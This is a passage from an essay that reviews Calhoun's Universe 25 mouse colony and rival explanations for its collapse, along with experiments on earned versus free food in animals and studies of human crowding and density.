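| Börsch-Haubold and colleagues: wild house mice | 20 in each | No | Researchers thinned one colony | Both grew for eight months | Did not arise |

All these mice had free food, and most could not leave. If abundance in a closed pen were enough to destroy a colony, Kessler's populations should have been among the first to collapse. Something else must have caused Universe 25 to collapse, perhaps in combination with abundance and confinement.

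### Germs and genes

Calhoun faced questions about other possible causes when he presented Universe 25 in London in 1972. He conceded that the study was not "a balanced experiment," which would have compared matching pens that differed in one respect at a time. Without that comparison, he could respond to rival explanations only with argument and observation, and not all of his answers were equally strong.

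Calhoun was least convincing on infection. His team cleared out most of the droppings and soiled bedding every six weeks to two months but sterilized nothing. He admitted the husbandry was not very sanitary, but thought sterilizing was unnecessary in a closed system and said his mice survived better than those in most laboratory colonies. Gwern replies that this survival claim can hardly include the pups, and quotes an industry professional who says disease can bring down a breeder's rodent colony every two or three years.

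A lethal epidemic is a poor explanation for the end of Universe 25, because the last mice were very old. Gwizdałła and Duś (2026) note in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* that the final 27 were all at least 987 days old. The oldest males in the modern aging study they used for life spans lived little more than 900 days. An infection that left mice healthy but sterile is harder to rule out, and crowding would have helped it spread. Gwern proposes testing for infection by putting a few survivors into a healthy colony and seeing whether that colony gets sick. Marsden did pair some of Calhoun's mice with outsiders, but to see whether they would mate, and Gwern could find no stored tissue to test now.

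Some of the genetic objections are stronger than others. BALB/c is an inbred strain. Breeders have mated brothers with sisters for so many generations that the mice are nearly identical genetically, and further mating between relatives can't make them much more alike. This weakens Gwern's argument that four founding pairs, with a few dominant males doing most of the breeding, would have made the colony even more inbred. Calhoun himself said that the first generation would have been genetically very like the last.

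Gwern also suggests a "mutational meltdown," in which an easy life lets every animal survive, so harmful mutations build up until no animal can reproduce. Calhoun conceded that some mutation had probably occurred. He had noticed about a dozen mice that ran in circles, though he thought an infection might have caused the circling.

The timing makes a meltdown unlikely. A mouse needs about ten weeks from birth to its first litter, so the colony had time for at most eight generations between the first litters and the last surviving pup. Breeders have kept BALB/c mice going for far more generations than that, and Gwern grants that Universe 25 may not have run long enough for a meltdown.

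A better objection is that BALB/c mice may be unusually bad at living in a crowd. They tend to be anxious, and the males aggressive. Kessler's mixture of four strains reached a higher density and kept breeding. Calhoun attributed this to Kessler's larger number of founders, and Gwern to their greater genetic variety. Kessler's design changed both, but Calhoun later varied the number of founders and found little effect, which favors Gwern's explanation. The cage results suggest that BALB/c mice can tolerate density itself, so any weakness in the strain would have to involve mating, territory or the care of young.

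Gwern's essay is the most thorough critique of Universe 25, and Gwern is right that Calhoun published far too little about his other colonies. But Gwern wrongly says that the population had only halved when *Death Squared* appeared. The paper's final count was 27 mice, about one-eightieth of the peak. Gwern also finds only two outside replications, Kessler's and Hammock's, which is fair if a replication has to copy Calhoun's design closely. But this leaves out the colonies of Southwick, Crowcroft and Rowe, and Terman, which strengthen Gwern's case.

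### Walls, males and observers

Calhoun favored the lack of emigration as a factor. Kessler's connected enclosures, the extra space that Crowcroft and Rowe gave their mice, and experiments with wild voles in open grassland all support his view. In one vole experiment, a fenced population reached about three times the density of its unfenced neighbors, stripped the grass and starved.

Confinement alone cannot explain the collapse, though. Kessler's mice stayed at a steady density before he opened the exit, and Terman's closed colonies stopped growing without permanently harming their members. When surplus young males leave through an exit, density falls, the remaining mice have fewer unwanted encounters, and fewer animals compete for each territory. The exit experiments show that at least one of these changes helps, but not which one.

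A few strong males might have monopolized breeding by holding the best parts of Universe 25, even though it lacked the dead-end pens of the rat experiments. Breeding was uneven. Gwizdałła and Duś report from Calhoun's paper that one zone produced 13 young during the growth phase and another produced 111. The differences did not follow the position of the zones or of the food hoppers, which counts against the layout as the cause.

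Monopoly by a few males also doesn't explain why nearly all the young females in Universe 25 failed to conceive, unless competition among the males harmed the females too. A male who keeps his rivals away from the females still fathers litters himself. In the colonies run by Mikula and colleagues, males of the western European subspecies seem to have kept tighter control of the females. The chance that two pups in a litter had different fathers was 4 percent in one colony and 15 percent in the other, and both colonies grew.

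The 1972 audience also wondered whether the observers had disturbed the mice, which they had marked with colors to tell them apart. Handling and cleaning can upset a nursing mother, but Calhoun's team was handling mice while the colony repeatedly doubled, and other colonies have tolerated more disturbance. Mikula and colleagues tattooed pups, clipped their toes, injected them with transponders and held inspections of up to six hours, and their mice still multiplied. Hammock drove adults out of the nest to count the pups, yet at one stage 84 percent of the pups in his large pen survived. Universe 25 may have lost some litters to disturbance, perhaps more as the pen filled up and every visit affected more animals, but disturbance doesn't explain well why a generation never courted.

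### The mothers

Calhoun attributed the last generation's damage to early rejection by their mothers. Unlike the other explanations, this explains why the damage lasted after the crowding had gone. It also fits what happened in Southwick's and Hammock's colonies, where care of the young broke down too.

But many of Kessler's and Terman's animals recovered, even though their colonies also reproduced poorly. Why did they recover when Calhoun's survivors did not?

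A colony's fate may depend on whether its rejected pups die. In Hammock's boxes the adults ate them, so no badly reared mouse grew up. In Universe 25 many expelled pups were old enough to feed themselves and reached adulthood. If this is right, abundance contributed to the disaster by keeping badly reared mice alive. That would not mean an easy life harms an animal whose upbringing was normal. This is only a conjecture, since Kessler's survivors may also have been badly reared.

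An experimenter could have tested whether poor mothering or genetic defects were to blame by swapping newborns around day 550. Calm mothers in an uncrowded pen would have raised pups from Universe 25, while females in Universe 25 raised those mothers' own pups. If upbringing was the cause, the Universe 25 pups should grow up normal and the others should not. If the cause was genetic, the Universe 25 pups should develop abnormally wherever they lived. An infection could confuse the results, because the Universe 25 pups might carry it to their new home, but then their foster families should fall ill too. Gwern suggested fostering as a test, and it would have been cheap, but the colony had no newborns left to swap by the time Calhoun knew the outcome.

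### A colony in a computer

Half a century later, Gwizdałła and Duś tried to reproduce Universe 25 in a simulation. They used an agent-based model, a program that follows each animal separately and applies the same rules to all of them. Each step represents one day.

In the program's growth phase, a mouse's daily chance of dying depends on its age and sex. Each female has a fixed chance of becoming pregnant, which the researchers call mate readiness. The program draws the size of her litter from a bell curve and makes slightly more than half of the pups male. It also delays the founders' breeding, because Calhoun's first litters came surprisingly late.

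Gwizdałła and Duś then looked for settings that roughly matched Calhoun's count on day 315, which was 620 mice, including 150 adults. The best settings had a mate readiness of 0.01 or 0.02, average litters of 8 to 10 pups and a wait of 60 to 70 days. Several quite different combinations did about equally well. They also had to lengthen the natural life span of the simulated mice, because Calhoun's last survivors were older than the maximum age in the source they had used.

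Gwizdałła and Duś accepted a run if both the total and the number of adults came within 20 mice of their targets. Even with good settings, only tens of runs out of thousands passed. Their scoring formula uses a target of 640 instead of 620, but the error is too small to matter much. The closest run had 629 mice, 156 of them adults. Because each colony started with only eight mice, its fate depended a good deal on chance. Runs with identical settings could differ by several tens of percent, and in some the colony died out before it was established.

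The program models the decline with additional rules that take effect once the population passes a critical number. Mothers may abandon whole litters, and some males become "beautiful ones" and never mate again. Every mouse also has a score, which begins at 1 and falls whenever the colony is too full. With a critical number of 350, for example, a population of 700 would halve a mouse's score. A male's score is his chance of fathering a litter when the program picks him, and a female's litters get smaller as her score falls. Scores never rise, and pups start with the average of their parents' scores.

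Two of the runs that Gwizdałła and Duś display, with critical numbers of about 300 to 400, follow Calhoun's curve fairly closely up to day 800. They stop the comparison there because Calhoun's team later removed part of the population. They reasonably conclude that his result is one course such a colony could take.

The model's match with the real colony does not explain why that colony failed. Gwizdałła and Duś wrote the decline into the rules. Once the pen is too full, fertility falls, it cannot recover in any living mouse, and the young inherit the loss. Gwizdałła and Duś interpret the score as deviant behavior, but the program would produce the same curve if the score represented a burden of mutations or an infection that mothers pass to their pups. The model also cannot separate density from a shortage of roles, because the pen never changes size and the critical number is a count of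 mice. It has no variable for food or effort. Gwizdałła and Duś rightly take no position on the cause.

Gwizdałła and Duś's most useful contribution may be their recalculation of how fast the population grew. Calhoun wrote that it doubled every 55 days in the growth phase. But if it grew from 8 mice on day 104 to 620 on day 315, it doubled about 6.3 times in 211 days, or once every 34 days. Gwizdałła and Duś put it at about 33. At Calhoun's rate, 8 mice would have become only about 115 by day 315.

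But Calhoun may not have been wrong. Suppose all four founding females gave birth around day 104 and had seven pups each. The colony would then have jumped from 8 mice to 36. Growing from 36 to 620 takes about 4.1 doublings, or one every 51 days, which is close to Calhoun's 55. The doubling time depends on whether the count starts before or after the first litters. The 55-day figure roughly summarizes a few months of growth in one pen, though some writers repeat it as a law of mouse utopia.

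### The colony that had to work for its food

The argument about automation depends most on the claim that getting everything without effort ruined the mice, and none of these experiments tested it. Calhoun never ran a matching colony in which food was scarce or the mice had to work for every meal. Neither did Kessler, Hammock or the others, who also gave their animals all the food they wanted.

The summer enclosure kept by Börsch-Haubold and colleagues comes closest to comparing different levels of abundance. The better-fed mice there multiplied faster, but both colonies had enough to eat, the summer colony also had longer days, and the researchers thinned it before any collapse could happen. The fenced voles did run short of food, but we can learn little from starving animals about those that must work for their food and then eat their fill.

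Calhoun came closer by accident in his earlier work with rats. The colonies fed on hard pellets, which took time and effort to eat, formed a behavioral sink and lost the most young. Calhoun blamed the presence of other rats at the hopper rather than the effort of eating, and he was probably right. Still, anyone who cites his animals as evidence that effort is good for them has to explain why the colonies that took longest to eat did worst.

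The symptoms in Universe 25 don't point to plenty as the cause either. *The Suicidal Animal*, a history of research on self-destruction in animals, describes the Rodent Ecology Project at Johns Hopkins, where Calhoun worked in the 1940s. The project aimed to control rats by restricting their food, water and nesting sites. The researchers expected the rats to compete harder and therefore become violent, breed badly and die. Later writers blamed abundance for much the same symptoms that Calhoun's colleagues had hoped to produce with scarcity.

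Mice on short rations have fewer young, so a hungry colony would soon be less crowded than a well-fed one, and a difference between them might come from density. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would have to keep removing mice from the well-fed colony to match the numbers. Making mice work for an unlimited supply of food would be a cleaner test, because they could eat as much as Calhoun's did. Psychologists have run such experiments on individual animals, but nobody appears to have run one on a whole colony over several generations. Until someone does, we won't know whether the mice in Universe 25 would have fared better, worse or the same if they had had to work for their food.

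## Are animals worse off when they get food without effort or control?

Since the 1960s psychologists have compared animals that earn their food with animals that are given it, studying individuals and small groups, not whole colonies. Their experiments suggest that control over rewards makes young animals less fearful, and that many well-fed animals will do a little work by choice. The evidence that free food harms an animal is much weaker.

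Earned food differs from free food in several ways. An animal that presses a lever for food makes an effort, controls when it eats, and has a device to investigate, which may be a welcome novelty in a dull cage. In some experiments it also needs company, because the lever works only when a partner is present. Most experiments change at least two of these four factors together, and popular reports tend to attribute the results to effort.

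The researchers measured fear, exploration, persistence and hormones, but not purpose. A rat that stays calm in a strange place may just be good at coping with stress.

### The same food without the control

To isolate the effect of control, experimenters link two cages in a yoked design. When the animal in one cage, called the "master", presses a lever, a pellet drops into both cages. The yoked animal in the other cage has a lever that does nothing. Both animals get the same number of pellets at the same times, but only the master controls when. If the two later behave differently, the amount of food can't be the reason.

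In an experiment published in 1973, Justin Joffe, Richard Rawson and James Mulick raised some rats with control over their surroundings and others without it. Rats in the first group, called masters, pressed levers to get food and water and to change the lighting. Each master had a yoked partner that got the same food, water and lighting changes at the same times but couldn't control them. The team later put each rat in an open field, a bare arena that frightens most rats. The masters explored more and left fewer droppings, which experimenters count as a measure of fear.

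Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, applied the design to 20 infant rhesus monkeys, raised in five groups of four from the second month of life. Two "master" groups had devices they could operate to get food, water and treats. Two yoked groups had devices that didn't work, but they received the same rewards whenever a monkey in the master group they were paired with operated its device successfully. The fifth group grew up in a standard laboratory cage without the devices or the variety of treats.

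The tests began when the monkeys were about six months old. Masters showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot than yoked monkeys did, and they explored a playroom more. When the researchers separated the monkeys from their companions, the masters coped no better unless they could actively respond to the situation, in which case they seemed to adapt better. Control over food apparently taught the monkeys to act when they could, but it did not make them tougher in general.

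On most measures the yoked monkeys were no different from those in the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues concluded that control had helped the masters and that uncontrollable treats had not harmed the yoked monkeys. This is evidence against the idea that unearned goods are harmful in themselves, but it isn't conclusive, because monkeys in a standard cage also depend on keepers for their food. Perhaps every captive monkey without a working lever lacks something that a wild one has. The experiment was also small. Since the monkeys lived and pressed levers in groups, the main comparison was between two groups of masters and two yoked groups, and a single bold or timid monkey could have influenced its companions.

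Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, used a similar design with 12 infant monkeys. For 12 weeks, some monkeys (the "masters") pressed a lever for treats, while the others got treats when a master pressed. The masters pressed more, but the two groups did not differ in their resting level of cortisol, a stress hormone. The study found no sign that unearned treats were stressful, though 12 monkeys are too few to rule out a modest difference.

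Some of the apparent benefit of control in the yoked design may also come from good timing. A master presses when it is hungry, so its pellet arrives when it wants one, while its yoked partner may be asleep when the food comes. The same food is therefore worth less to the yoked animal.

A yoked monkey is like someone who receives whatever groceries a neighbor orders, whenever the neighbor orders them. Calhoun's mice in Universe 25, by contrast, could go to a full hopper when they felt hungry, so they had a good deal of control over their food even though getting it took little effort. A cash income is more like the hopper, since the person who receives it decides what to buy and when.

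If a lack of control harmed those mice, it was more likely a lack of control over one another. A young male could fight for a territory day after day and still have none. Like the yoked animals, he could not change the outcome. This is a conjecture, because nobody has run a yoked experiment on social standing, but it fits the mice's behavior better than the claim that free food spoiled them.

### Rats that dig for cereal

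In the best-known recent experiments on effort, the neuroscientist Kelly Lambert had rats dig for Froot Loops cereal. Medical Xpress (2022) calls these rats "workers" and those given the cereal without digging "trust fund" rats. It reports that the workers persisted longer at stressful tasks. The two groups' lives differed much less than the nicknames suggest.

In *Contingency-based emotional resilience*, Lambert, Hyer and colleagues (2014) sorted 34 young male rats by how much they wriggled when held on their backs, then assigned half of each type to dig for cereal. Each digger had up to six minutes alone in an arena with four mounds of bedding. The cereal lay on top of the mounds in the first week and near the bottom by the fourth. Each digger was paired with a rat that spent the same amount of time in the arena, with the mounds present, but found its cereal lying in the open. From the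 second week on, the paired rat also got the same number of pieces as its digger.

Training took place on weekdays for four weeks, so no rat dug for more than two hours in total. Both groups had unlimited food in their home cages for about 20 hours a day, so any benefit from digging came to animals that already had plenty to eat.

The researchers then taught all the rats that one of eight wells in a round arena held cereal. One day they left that well empty and watched each rat for five minutes. The diggers spent 2.4 times as long near that well as the other rats did. The other rats made more visits to wells overall, averaging 11 compared with the diggers' 7.6. They were also more than twice as likely to interrupt their grooming, which Lambert and colleagues take as a sign of anxiety.

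The team also measured DHEA, a hormone associated with resilience, and corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats, in the rats' droppings after an earlier, mildly difficult trial in the same arena. The ratio of DHEA to corticosterone averaged 3.69 in the diggers, with wide variation between rats, and 1.29 in the others.

Some of these differences only just passed the usual 5 percent test for chance, and the team tested many measures, so one or two may be flukes. The evidence for the difference in grooming is much stronger. Training did not affect freezing, a standard sign of fear, or activity in the three brain regions where the team measured it. The earlier results that Lambert and colleagues cite in support come from their own laboratory.

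The behavior at the empty well is hard to interpret. Lambert and colleagues had predicted "varied and flexible responses" from the rats that coped best, but the diggers explored less and stayed by the well. The team calls this a targeted search, which is reasonable, since the well had held food for days. But it could also be stubbornness, because four weeks of learning that searching turns up hidden cereal might be enough to make rats search longer. That would explain the time they spent at the well, but not the grooming or hormone results.

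Lambert and colleagues say that the diggers' rewards depended on what they did and the other rats' rewards did not. But the other rats had to walk over to the cereal and eat it, so both groups had control in that sense. The diggers had to work and search more. The experiment is therefore better evidence about effort and skill than about control, and it cannot separate the effort of digging from the interest of searching.

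An experiment on mice by Alexander Johnson and Michela Gallagher isolates effort better. According to Scientific American's *Mice Prefer Treats They Worked Harder to Get*, the mice pressed one lever for a drop of sugar water and another for a drop with a different taste. One treat always took a single press, while the other took one press at first, then five, then 10, then 15. Later, when both treats were available in the home cage without pressing, the mice strongly preferred the one they had worked harder for. They had controlled both treats equally, so control can't explain the preference.

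*Training Willpower* (2022) describes one explanation, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness. An animal that is repeatedly rewarded after hard work comes to associate the feeling of effort with reward, so effort itself becomes attractive. On this theory, hard work that never brought a reward would not become attractive.

Lambert has since taught rats to drive small cars to their cereal. WGBH's *These scientists taught rats to drive tiny cars* (2024) reports that most of them seem to prefer driving there to walking. Unlike the diggers, these rats had a choice, but driving isn't necessarily harder than walking, and it is certainly more novel.

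### Working for food that is free

Many animals work for part of their meal even when identical food is free. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. Glen Jensen described it in 1963, after giving 200 rats a choice between a dish of food and a bar that delivered the same food. Rats that had made more rewarded presses in training favored the bar more strongly. In 1969 Allen Neuringer reported that pigeons pecked a disk for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets even when the same food was freely available.

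Researchers have since found the behavior in many species. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* (2023), a study of grey parrots, lists mice, giraffes, crows and Siamese fighting fish among them. People do it too, at least when a lever delivers candy or cash. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* (2025) still presents the behavior as a puzzle for theories in which animals seek the most reward for the least effort.

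Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997) argued in *Free food or earned food?* that animals contrafreeload, or work for food when the same food is freely available, to gather information. In the wild, the best feeding place today may be empty next week, and an animal that has kept checking the second-best place will know where to go. Similarly, pressing a lever shows the animal whether the lever still works, even though the pellet is worth the same as a free one. Long training can also make a lever attractive because the animal has so often eaten after pressing it, but untrained animals contrafreeload as well.

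This theory makes sense of when animals work for food. They work less as they get hungrier and as the earned food gets harder to obtain. A device that produces some change, such as a light or a sound, attracts them, but too much change puts them off. If they valued effort for its own sake, a harder task should not discourage them.

Hungry animals go straight to the free dish, while well-fed animals are freer to be curious. This goes against the moral that people draw from Universe 25. If plenty destroyed the will to work, well-fed animals should be the first to stop pressing the lever. An experimenter who wanted rats to work by choice would do better to feed them well and give them an interesting lever than to keep them hungry.

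A rival theory is based on control. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* (2020) describes the psychologist Robert White's idea that animals need to affect their surroundings, so succeeding at a task is its own reward. The two theories are compatible, but one could test them against each other. An animal that presses a lever for information should lose interest once the lever becomes perfectly predictable, whereas one that presses for control should keep pressing.

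The goat study also notes that nobody has reported contrafreeloading in animals living in the wild. The behavior may therefore be related to captivity, where food is plentiful and there is little else to do. If so, it would still be relevant to Universe 25, whose mice were also captive, but it would be a poor guide to what animals need in general.

Domestic cats are the best-known exception. In a laboratory study published in 1971, six cats trained to touch a plate for food ate the free food first. But the experimenters kept them at 85 to 90 percent of their normal weight, and hunger reduces contrafreeloading in other species. *Domestic cats prefer freely available food over food that requires effort* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021) reports a test of normally fed cats in their own homes. Owners put equal amounts of food in a puzzle and on a tray, and gave the cat half an hour with both. Three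 of the 20 cats dropped out because they would not eat from the puzzle in training. Of the 17 that finished, none ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle.

More active cats showed no more interest in the puzzle than less active ones. Delgado and colleagues suggest that cats save energy wherever they can, and point out that free-roaming feral cats spend almost 90 percent of their time inactive and less than 1 percent hunting. Pet dogs fall between rats and cats. They will work for food but don't prefer it to free food, as the title of *Domestic pet dogs do not show a preference to contrafreeload* (2024) indicates. Domestication may be a factor, since white leghorn hens contrafreeload less than the jungle fowl they descend from. Anyone who uses the rat results to argue that living creatures need to work for food has to explain why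 people should resemble rats more than cats.

An animal that works for food it could get free isn't necessarily doing well. *Higher levels of D2R and D3R in the frontal–striatal regions* (2025) describes rats that had been given morphine and could drink sugar water from a bottle or press a lever for the same sugar water. It treats the share they got by pressing as a measure of compulsion, while some other researchers regard pressing beside a full bottle as healthy curiosity. Both interpretations may be right for different rats, but telling which applies would require another sign of how the animal is doing.

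### What the experiments varied

The table sets out what differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Effort | Control over food | Novelty | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master and yoked rats or monkeys | Slightly more for masters | Masters only | Working devices for masters | Same |
| Yoked monkeys and monkeys in a standard cage | Little in either group | No working devices in either group | More treats for yoked monkeys | Same |
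| Lambert and colleagues: digging rats and their counterparts | More for diggers | Some in both groups | More searching for diggers | Same |
| Mice choosing between two earned treats | More for one treat | Same | Similar | Same |
| Earned and free food side by side | More for earned food | The animal can choose either | More for earned food | Same |

The mice in Universe 25 had plenty of control over their food and got it with little effort, but they had little novelty after the first months and were badly overcrowded. The yoked experiments concern control, which the mice had, so they give no reason to think the food hoppers harmed them. Lambert's experiments with digging rats give some reason to think the mice would have coped better with a daily task. But those rats dug alone in a quiet arena and didn't have to get past a crowd of defeated males to reach the mounds.

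### When the task needs a partner

Calhoun tried to make tasks part of life in a colony. He got the idea partly from some low-ranking rats in one of his early outdoor pens, which had partly withdrawn from the rest of the colony. They dug a burrow in a new way, packing the loose dirt into a ball and rolling it out, which Calhoun compared to the invention of the wheel. He came to think that animals under social pressure could be creative, and he began to design enclosures that would train them to live together at high density.

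The most hopeful result came from Universe 34, a mouse colony that Ings (2024) calls Calhoun's last great experiment. The mice lived in divided communities and had to learn to collaborate to get any resources. In *What rats can teach us about the dangers of overcrowding*, a review of two books about Calhoun, Ings writes that their birth rate stabilized and that they grew healthier and lived longer.

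This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a whole colony that works for its food. Its success fits the view that mice do better with something to do, but other explanations fit equally well. The divided space may have spared the mice many unwanted encounters, as Calhoun's own theory would predict. The tasks may also have limited how many mice could eat at once, and so how fast the colony grew. To show that collaboration caused the success, Calhoun would have needed a second colony with the same divisions but food that required no work.

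*From Mice to Men* describes an earlier rat experiment by Calhoun that went badly wrong. He built a drinking device with two channels side by side and a lever at the end of each, and used it in two neighboring pens of 16 rats. In one pen, the levers released water only when a rat stood in each channel, so the rats learned to wait at the entrance for a partner and go in together. In the other, the levers worked only for a rat that was alone, so the rats learned to avoid each other.

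In the pen where rats drank in pairs, all of them got enough water. In the other pen they drank alone, which took twice as much time at the device, and they sometimes ran a little short. One of these rats learned to climb onto the water tank and jump the electrified fence into the first pen, where the device was more often free. When it entered a channel, a resident rat, which had learned to drink in pairs, came and stood in the other channel. This unlocked the water for both. But the invader had learned to drink alone, so it backed out, seized the resident by the tail or hind feet and dragged it away.

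This went on for many days. The residents kept coming to help and never fought back. Half of them died of their wounds, and Calhoun killed the rest because their injuries were so severe.

Calhoun thought the residents had acquired an "altruistic value," along with a taboo against attacking any rat that stood in the right place. But thirst alone could have brought them over, because in their pen a rat waiting at the device had always meant that water was available to whoever joined it. Thirst doesn't explain why they didn't fight back, but laboratory rats can be docile, and this invader may have been unusually fierce. Calhoun reports only one such episode, between two pens.

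A single case is still enough to refute the claim that a role always benefits whoever holds it. Those rats had a recognized task that required effort and brought a reward, and a partner who depended on them, which is most of what people say the mice in Universe 25 lacked. The role killed them because Calhoun had made it the only way to get water, and they kept performing it after the partner had changed.

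A live-in carer whose client hits her is in a similar position. She has useful work and someone who needs her, and she may stay because the job comes with her room. Anyone counting roles would count hers, but to find out whether it is good for her, they would have to ask how she is treated and whether she could leave and still have somewhere to live.

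## Does crowding do to people what it did to Calhoun's mice?

When Calhoun presented Universe 25 in London in 1972, an audience member asked what it implied for people. The comparative anatomist J. Z. Young, who chaired the session, advised Calhoun to be very cautious about extrapolating from mice to men. The remark troubled Calhoun, and he made it the starting point of his lecture *From Mice to Men* the following spring.

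Calhoun replied that medicine extrapolates from animals all the time. Researchers were then starting to study a combination of drugs for lupus because of results in mice that inherit a similar disease. Others had found that stress, including stress from crowding, affected how often rats and monkeys got stomach ulcers, and implied that the same was true of people. Calhoun saw no good reason to accept animals as models of the human body but not of human social life. He wanted scientists to assume that a principle found in one species holds for every species until someone demonstrates a difference.

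His lupus example doesn't support this rule. The mouse results gave researchers a reason to run a controlled trial in patients, but nobody proposed skipping it and presuming that the drugs worked.

The rule that people are like mice until proven otherwise also gives no way to choose which animal result to start from. Calhoun's colony died out, while Kessler's crowded mice held steady at a higher density and bred normally once they had more room. Applied to both results, the rule predicts both collapse and recovery.

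### What a sound transfer needs

Calhoun made a bold comparison between how far mice range from home and how far church members live from their church. Trappers catch a mouse most often near its home, and catches decline with distance along a bell-shaped curve. Calhoun plotted where the members of a Presbyterian church in Kensington, Maryland, lived and got the same curve. He also found that liberal churches drew members from farther away than conservative ones, much as recently evolved species of mice and shrews range farther than older ones.

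Distance discourages mice and churchgoers for different reasons, so although the curves may well match, we can learn little from the match about what would happen to a church if its circumstances changed. Likewise, crowded rats and crowded city districts may both have high death rates, but from different causes.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), describes a stricter way to apply an animal result to people. Researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the animal, then compare the animal with people at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. They don't have to check every step, because an early difference matters only if it changes what happens later. This avoids circularity, since researchers who already knew the whole human mechanism wouldn't need the animal study.

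Calhoun's explanation of Universe 25 suits this method well because it has distinct steps. In his account, a shortage of places led to contact that the mice could not avoid, which led to attacks on litters and young that never learned to court. People might differ from mice at any of these steps, most obviously in how they handle contact, since they can put up walls, agree on rules, take turns or go out for a walk. Research on human density mainly tests the contact step and looks for harm that might follow from it.

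Calhoun predicted that crowded people would have more children, not fewer. He thought crowding damages an animal's most complex behavior, which is courtship, mating and the defense of territory in mice, and the use of ideas in people. He therefore expected crowded couples to fail to understand the reasons for limiting their families. The problem is that almost any birth rate could support the comparison with mice, because a fall would resemble what happened in the pen and a rise would confirm his theory. But Calhoun did predict a rise, and he believed that researchers in Chicago had found one.

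### People per acre and people per room

In the Chicago study, *Population Density and Pathology*, Galle, Gove and McPherson (1972) separated people per acre from people per room. A tower of large apartments may have many people per acre but few per room, while a farm cottage with nine children has the reverse. Once the sociologists allowed for class and ethnicity, people per acre no longer predicted social problems, but people per room still did.

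*When Density Matters* (Cohen and Sherrod, 1978) summarizes the associations that remained. Chicago districts with more people per room had higher death rates, more young people on public assistance and more births. Districts whose homes had more rooms had fewer people sent to mental hospitals.

The result for births is weaker than Calhoun thought, because each baby adds to the number of people per room. A couple with five children has more people per room than a couple with one child in the same size home, even if the size of the home had no influence on how many children they wanted. The Chicago data therefore can't show whether crowding led people to have more children or was a result of their having more.

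The result for deaths depends on the statistical method. In 1965 Halliman Winsborough studied the same 75 districts and adjusted for social status, migration and housing quality. He found that districts with more people per room had lower death rates overall, and only infant deaths were higher. Ward (1975), in *Methodological considerations in the study of population density and social pathology*, repeated an earlier analysis with different measures of class and ethnicity and got results that differed in several significant ways. McPherson, one of the three original authors, later added more data and also found weaker links, according to Cohen and Sherrod.

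These disagreements arise because poor families tend to live in small homes. To isolate the effect of crowding, a researcher has to estimate the harm done by poverty and subtract it. Some of that harm will look like the effect of crowding if the measure of poverty is crude, but an adjustment that includes housing quality may also remove some of the harm that crowding did.

Cohen and Sherrod collected similar studies from other places, all of which adjusted for at least some differences in wealth, education or ethnicity.

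| Place | Evidence | What went with more people per room |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 29 census tracts | More juvenile delinquency; no link with eight other measures |
| Netherlands | Nine measures of mental and physical health | Slightly better health on most measures |
| Edmonton | 30 census tracts | Slightly more public assistance; no link with delinquency |
| New York | 338 health districts | No link with mental illness, delinquency or infant death |
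| Chicago, analyzed in 1965 | 75 districts | More infant deaths, but fewer deaths overall |
| Chicago, analyzed in 1972 | The same 75 districts | More deaths, more births and more young people on assistance |
| Canada | 560 households | Small harm to children's health and development |

Nothing in the table looks like Universe 25. But studies of districts can miss real harm, because a district's average doesn't show whether the people who fell ill lived in crowded homes. Tuberculosis spreads through shared air, so crowded homes should have more of it, yet Cohen and Sherrod found that these studies consistently showed either no link or less tuberculosis where homes were fuller. If the studies missed an effect on tuberculosis, they could have missed effects on mental health too.

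The Canadian survey avoids this problem because Alan Booth and his colleagues interviewed and physically examined members of individual households. Booth concluded that crowding seldom affected people and that its effects were modest when it did. The main exceptions were children and people already under strain, for instance from a low income.

### Students in small rooms

The psychologist Jonathan Freedman tried to separate the effects of crowding from those of poverty by studying crowding in the laboratory. Ramsden's *From Rodent Utopia to Urban Hell* describes how Freedman gave groups of high school and university students various tasks in rooms of different sizes, keeping group size constant. He looked for signs of stress, discomfort, aggression and competitiveness. Students in small rooms did about as well as those in large ones, and density had no appreciable bad effect.

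Freedman's design isolates density better than the district studies do, but it leaves out most of what made the pen stressful. The students had nothing important to lose and knew they would soon go home. Kirkus Reviews' *Crowding and Behavior* (1975), a review of Freedman's book, noted that his experiments did not seem to cover long periods.

Other psychologists got different results even in short experiments. In *Density does affect task performance*, Paulus reports three experiments with 236 undergraduates. Students performed worse in larger groups and when they sat closer together, and men also performed worse in smaller rooms. Task difficulty may partly explain why these results conflict with Freedman's. Cohen and Sherrod compared the experiments and found that density impaired performance on complex tasks but not on simple ones. They suggest that keeping track of other people uses up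 attention, but that simple tasks need little of it.

Under Freedman's "density-intensity" theory, density still matters because it strengthens whatever reaction people are already having. For example, crowding makes a good match at a stadium more exciting and a bad afternoon in a waiting room worse. *A Social-Psychological Model of Human Crowding Phenomena* (Stokols, 1972) reports that in one of Freedman's experiments, women in the small room were friendlier and more intimate with one another than men were.

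The theory explains some familiar experiences. *Stress and Incongruity Theory* (Streufert, Nogami and Streufert, 1981) points out that most guests at a cocktail party don't feel particularly crowded, although the same people working on a task in the same amount of space probably would. But density-intensity is easy to apply after the fact. If a crowded group quarrels, one can always say its members were already irritable. A fair test has to set the mood in advance. *The perception of crowding*, a dissertation, did this by showing people cheerful, neutral or gloomy films before measuring how crowded they felt. The cheerful film made people feel less crowded, but only in groups that included both sexes. That gives the theory some support, but less than one would expect for a general law.

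Even if Freedman is right, crowding can still do harm. Universe 25 was already violent when its growth slowed, so on his theory further crowding should have made things worse. But his theory does rule out density alone making a contented group violent.

### When people feel crowded

Daniel Stokols, then a graduate student in psychology, thought Freedman was wrong to start by treating crowding as a matter of space. He insisted on distinguishing density from crowding, and proposed that people feel crowded when they want more space than they have. They then try to relieve the stress, perhaps by moving away or by seeing the situation differently, and the stress continues if they fail.

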